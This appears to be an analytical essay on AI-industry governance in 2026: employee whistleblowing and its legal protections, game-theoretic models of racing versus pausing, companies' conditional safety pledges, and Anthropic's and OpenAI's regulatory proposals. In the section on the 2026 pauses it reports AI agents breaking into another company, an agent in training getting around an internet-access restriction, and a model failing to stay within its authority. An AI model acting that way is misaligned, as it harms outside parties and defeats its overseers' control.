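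Insiders also know things that outsiders cannot find out. Nobody could have campaigned against OpenAI's exit agreement while everyone who had signed it was forbidden to mention it. Hubinger remarked that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and a journalist making the same claim would have been guessing.

People also tend to believe a warning that has cost the speaker something. Suppose an engineer warns that her company is dangerous, and the public thinks it equally likely that she is sincere and that she wants attention. Say that 10% of sincere engineers would give up $2 million to speak out, but only 0.5% of attention-seekers would. If she gives up the money, the odds that she is sincere become

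0.10 / 0.005 = 20

to 1. If she only posts an anonymous complaint, which 60% of sincere engineers and 20% of attention-seekers might do, the odds are 3 to 1.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was convincing for this reason. It showed that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes AI might kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that it will. His colleagues were in a position to know what people inside Anthropic think, so their support strengthened his claim about that.

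### Why most people stay quiet

Employees are more convincing when they give up a lot of money to object or resign, but the prospect of losing that money stops most of them from doing so. In September Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. An employee who expects to be able to sell her shares in a few months has a strong reason to wait. After selling, she may be rich enough to say what she likes, so a listing could keep employees quiet at first and lead many to leave later.

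Confidentiality limits what employees can say even when their company hasn't banned criticism. An engineer can say publicly that her company is reckless, but the details that would prove it are often trade secrets. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets staff share a lot with the evaluators, but not the designs of its models, and model designs were what Balesni and his colleagues were worried about at OpenAI.

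Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in her position could prove they were dismissed for objecting, and that everyone still at the company can see this. OpenAI also dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

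Resigning also removes a cautious person from a company that needs caution. Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI at OpenAI were still there. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that he told Fortune those who left had not coordinated their departures and were "individually giving up". When 14 people leave one at a time over several months, a company has time to adjust. If they had threatened to leave on the same day unless OpenAI met a particular demand, they might have won a concession. Some of them joined other companies' safety teams, so the field lost fewer safety researchers than OpenAI did.

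Employees' leverage may not last. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, has told staff at AI companies that they have less and less time to organise. Some staff, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, think AI could take over AI research entirely as early as 2027. A company whose models did the research would have much less to fear from a walkout.

### What the law protected in December 2026

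The United States had no federal law written to protect AI whistleblowers. Older laws mostly protect people who report crimes and other violations, so they are little help when the danger is legal, as thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter in June 2024. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, including those who report that a company has failed to deal with a specific danger. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). After the November elections, 80,000 Hours still listed such protection among the things Congress could pass.

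Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. These employees can report the danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

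SB 53 would probably have given Coxon little protection, since he worked on training models and addressed his warning to the public. It might protect Korbak and his colleagues for what they said inside OpenAI, if they could show that their statements described a specific danger and contributed to their dismissal. It does not protect sending a proposal to an outside researcher.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which must be in the public interest and concern something like a crime or a danger to health and safety. DeepMind's clause could not lawfully have prevented such a disclosure. An employee there thought the company might be using an unenforceable clause to intimidate people, and few engineers would want to challenge it in court at their own expense. The European Union's AI Act set August 2026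 as the date when the bloc's general whistleblowing rules would also cover breaches of the Act.

### Is it a strong record for the cost?

In November 2026 Wiblin called the track record of holding AI companies to account "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" behind it. He was referring to pressure from journalists and campaigners as well as from staff. He said this pressure works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and because the companies are afraid of losing talent.

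The OpenAI exit agreement is good evidence for his view. Within about a week, one employee's refusal to sign and a few articles freed many people to speak, and some of the later warnings depended on that. The employees who signed the Maven protest letter lost very little, and the protest kept a large company out of weapons work for several years. Even a small chance of results like these would justify writing a letter.

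However, his estimate leaves out most of what employees gave up. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million, about a dozen Google engineers resigned over Maven, and Korbak, Balesni and Wang lost their jobs. The famous campaigns also make objecting look more effective than it is, as they do in the history of technology. The biggest victory, Altman's return, went to the side that most campaigners for AI safety would have opposed.

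Companies have also conceded most readily when they had the least to lose. They have changed contract terms and let a small contract lapse, but advertising in ChatGPT and Google's military work went ahead. If companies make the easiest concessions first, the average success of past campaigns will overstate how well the next one is likely to do.

A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been privately promoting leaked in the autumn. It would have let the federal government halt dangerous training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft also overrode most state laws on frontier AI and seemed designed to stop states from halting a model themselves. After fierce criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part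 about state laws. By early November it had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them stop a company from training a model.

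## Can an AI company choose caution while it competes with others?

Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. A company that wants this may still be unwilling to slow down alone, because it may prefer a slow race to a fast one, but a fast race to losing. Whether it can risk being cautious then depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard descriptions of this situation, each with a different remedy.

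### Two games

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, they have time to make their models safe and neither falls behind. A company that pauses alone loses customers and barely makes the world safer. The numbers show how good each result is for company A, then for company B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
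| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks that B will pause with probability p, it can expect

pausing: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Pausing is better for a company when the probability that its rival will also pause is more than two thirds. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint only if the others show it too. Two companies that would both rather pause may race for years because each is only 60% sure that the other will pause.

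If the payoff of 3 rises to 5, perhaps because whoever gets ahead expects to dominate the market for good, racing brings 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p however likely B is to pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get if both paused.

In the assurance game, a company will pause if it has good evidence that its rival has paused, so inspectors can solve the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused, so inspectors help only if somebody acts on what they find. A government could, for example, fine every company that races, reducing that company's payoff by f. If f is more than 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If f is more than 2, each company does better to pause whatever its rival does.

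Repetition can sometimes replace the fine. If the companies face the same choice many times and can see what the other did, a company that breaks a pause gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. Let q be the chance that another round follows. Keeping the pause pays if

4 / (1 − q) > 5 + 2q / (1 − q)

which is true when q is more than one third. But a company may believe that winning this round would end the contest, because the winner's AI would then improve itself faster than anyone could follow. It has no later rounds to fear.

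A larger number of companies makes things worse. Suppose a company has five rivals, any of which could spoil a pause, and is 90% sure of each. The chance that all five pause is then

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

which is too low even in the assurance game. It would have to be about 92% sure of every one.

Nobody can measure the real payoffs. Altman and Amodei both talk as if they were in an assurance game, since each says he would accept limits that also applied to his competitors. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to say the same thing, because it gains if its rivals believe it and pause.

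### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

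A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The other variable, enmity (e), measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of

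s = μ / (n × e)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses c / (1 + e(n − 1)), with the same limit. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With any more caution than that, it would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. When μ is 4 and e is 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows.

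| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 8% | 33% |
| Every team knows them all | 23% | 45% |

In this model, more teams bring more danger, as expected. More surprisingly, information about who is ahead also adds danger, because a team that knows it is just behind knows how little safety it would have to give up to take the lead. The companies in the assurance game lack a different kind of information, about who has paused. The model cannot include that information because each team chooses only once.

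In the model, adding a third team can slightly reduce the danger if enmity is low and each team knows only its own capability. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious. But the model doesn't account for a team setting an example or persuading a government to act, as the founders of Anthropic hoped to do.

### Founding a more careful competitor

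Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company argues, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Amodei calls the strategy a race to the top, in which a company shows that careful building can also be profitable, so that companies compete on safety.

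Safety frameworks are the best evidence that an AI company can choose caution while it competes with others. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, listing the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain levels of capability. OpenAI published a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the *New York Times* that both rivals had policies like Anthropic's, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He added that companies might become less open as their models grew more powerful, and that laws might be needed to keep them open.

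Anthropic probably can't take credit for all of this. The organisation now called METR had helped to develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Without Anthropic, rivals would probably still have written policies, but later and perhaps with less detail. California's legislators also had these examples to work from when they required such frameworks in SB 53.

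Anthropic first tried restraint in the summer of 2022, when it had a working version of Claude and held it back, partly for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI started the boom anyway by releasing ChatGPT that November. The race began without Anthropic, which complicates the critics' charge that the company made everyone hurry. But Anthropic has since become one of the leaders in the race, and in November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who expects the company to spend the money on computing power so that it can reach self-improving AI "before its rivals do".

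A sharper objection, from Mowshowitz, is that a company can race to the top from second place. In Amodei's story, recruits tell other companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Anthropic needs to be a good employer with interesting models for that to happen, but it doesn't need the best model. A defender can reply that researchers need access to the newest systems to study their dangers, and that governments listen to the leaders. Those arguments justify having Anthropic close to the frontier, but it's much less clear that they justify Anthropic pushing the frontier forward.

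### Promises that depend on rivals

The first safety frameworks included promises to stop development. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 it removed that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

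OpenAI had written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

We would expect a company in an assurance game to include both clauses, and including them is more honest than making an absolute promise it would break under pressure. But the clauses also make restraint less likely, because every rival trying to estimate p can see that the others' caution has conditions. One careless release could lead a second company to relax its rules, and a third might then cite the second as a reason to do the same.

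Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave a general defence of revising these documents. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He thought critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revised their frameworks and whether they settled the open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, but his approach is sensible for technical details, such as which test shows that a model could help someone make a weapon. It works less well for a promise to pause, which matters only when keeping it would hurt the company. If the company can delete the promise at that point, its rivals can't rely on it much.

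### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Companies did hold back in 2026, even though this set back their own work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It made a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, suspending almost all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

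OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. It also had self-interested reasons to pause, since a company whose agents have attacked another firm faces lawsuits and nervous customers if it carries on and they attack again.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run until January is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models until it could detect misuse better. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Amodei's plan, he called six weeks "very substantial" because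 American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

Tech Trenches is less impressed. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares, so the products that currently bring in money arrived on time. The delay wasn't news either, since the company had disclosed it to investors as a business risk in its prospectus on 26 October. But the newsletter accepts that Anthropic really did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble.

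Investors also knew about the delay from the prospectus before they put in $81 billion. The shares rose again on the day Amodei announced it publicly, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. In the assurance game, a company that pauses alone gets a payoff of 0, but the real payoff for a six-week pause was evidently much better.

A longer pause would be harder. Tech Trenches also cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Rivals didn't wait for Anthropic in the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. The record shows that a leading company can tolerate losing weeks, and perhaps a few months, but no frontier developer has yet chosen to fall clearly behind.

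### The dispute with the Defense Department

A company can also show caution by refusing a customer, as Anthropic tried to do with the US Defense Department. In 2025 the department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and it then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

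On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had used mainly against firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with Hegseth's department.

Anthropic's rivals were willing to replace it. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks. It accepted the "lawful use" terms too, but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. To enforce those limits, it relied largely on existing law and its own technical safeguards. After an outcry, it added more explicit wording about surveillance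 of Americans. Google signed its classified agreement in April.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California soon blocked the government's measures temporarily, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the department, and neither had Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. It may have changed the terms on which the department got AI, since OpenAI would have had less reason to spell out limits on surveillance if Anthropic had not made them a public issue. The dispute also showed that a government can make caution more expensive than any competitor can. A company that loses a contract to a rival can look for other customers, but it may lose those too if its own government tries to blacklist it.

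### The proposals of 30 November

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking only one measure unilaterally, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that being open to inspection is different from slowing down. Any measure that slowed the industry depended on companies agreeing to it. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be forming an illegal cartel, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant an exemption.

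Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay. The governments were less keen, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asks for a law instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles. Amodei wants risk assessments at every stage. He also wants government agencies or licensed testers to examine frontier models, with the power to block their training and internal use as well as their release. Every frontier developer would have to let evaluators in, much as banks let in supervisors. An agency would also set capability thresholds and stop any model that crossed one without matching safeguards. Amodei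 prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no figures for them.

His remaining principle is a speed limit. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, with exceptions for safety work. Suppose that the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did. A wait of w days then delays the next model by about

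w × (1 − 1/k)

days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait costs 45 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait costs 81. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which fits Amodei's comparison with the control rod of a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days, and describes its own measures as experiments.

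Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, he faces the assurance game and better guarantees could satisfy him; otherwise, they would not make him stop.

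A few hours later Altman and Brockman published their own proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should commit to the same.

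OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures that Pachocki published on 22 November. On text from OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further large changes somewhere around 0.7. He admits that other companies use different data, and that reasoning at length makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build something much more powerful.

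Pachocki also conceded that publishing the numbers "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared standards outweighed this. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such openness makes a race more dangerous. Publishing them could still be worthwhile if the companies use the figures to agree on a limit, but no other developer had publicly agreed to one when Pachocki wrote.

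OpenAI had made a similar proposal a year earlier, when it called for frontier developers to share safety principles and find ways to reduce racing, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. The new post is more specific about what to measure but, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, it doesn't specify who would check the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules. An agreement without enforcement can hold only in an assurance game. Amodei's law could also work in a prisoner's dilemma because it would penalise racing, but only by companies subject to it.

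The conservative blog Hot Air argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that Amodei's plan to limit model training is hopeless because Chinese companies publish new models almost every month and would never admit Western inspectors. Amodei wants to slow those companies by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If the United States is six to twelve months ahead, as he believes, American companies could use some of that time for safety without losing the lead. The military and economic competition that Dafoe describes would still limit how long they could wait. The export controls also give China less reason to join an agreement later.

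### Whom the rules would help

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, thinks Anthropic's proposals serve Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules for their own benefit, usually to keep out competitors. In August 2026 he called federal testing a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks.

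The core of the argument is sound, because the cost of complying with a rule doesn't rise in proportion to a company's size. Suppose assessments and audits cost $20 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

Sacks also objected to the threshold in the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Leading models now use about 10^27, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). California's threshold is 10^26. As computing power gets cheaper, a 10^25 threshold would cover more small companies every year. In a post that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks granted that some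 of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Amodei says he wants the bill to cover only those companies, so the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold.

The wider charge is less convincing. A law that let an agency stop Anthropic's next training run would restrict the company it supposedly protects, although limits on development can favor whichever company is ahead when they take effect. Sacks has interests of his own as a technology investor. Safety advocates attacked the same draft because it would restrain Anthropic too little.

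Besides the limits on blocking a model and the override of state laws, critics objected to the draft's rules for evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the company they evaluated, as long as the amount didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July.

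Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft had turned older proposals into legal language for discussion. He compared the court procedure to how the government handles urgent dangers at workplaces and chemical plants, and said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that an accident at a chemical plant is limited in a way that losing control of an AI system might not be. He wanted the government to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court later. Mowshowitz is right that the government should act first when a danger could become irreversible within days. But Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable, because the government had tried to blacklist Anthropic eight months earlier.

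The November essay is much closer to what the critics wanted. It proposes licensed evaluators, would let an agency block a model before danger is imminent, and treats federal law as a minimum that states can exceed. It would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. The next text Anthropic's lobbyists hand to Congress will be better evidence than the essay of what the company wants.

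### What already binds the companies

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but no court can enforce these promises. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but said that one company breaking its promises would be enough to put the public in danger.

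California's SB 53 is more binding, but it mostly holds companies to promises they write themselves. A large frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. It must also follow the safety framework it publishes. But it may change that framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Mowshowitz notes that, in any case, Anthropic wrote a document to satisfy SB 53 that is separate from the policy it describes as its own.

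New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they handle severe risks and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Neither state requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

The penalties are also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If racing ahead of a cautious rival is worth even one extra day of sales, a fine of that size does not change the prisoner's dilemma.

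Congress could set larger penalties, and Democrats will take control of it in January 2027. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders already have a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, which is much more than either company asked for. The president, who could veto the bill, has said that he does not want to slow AI down.
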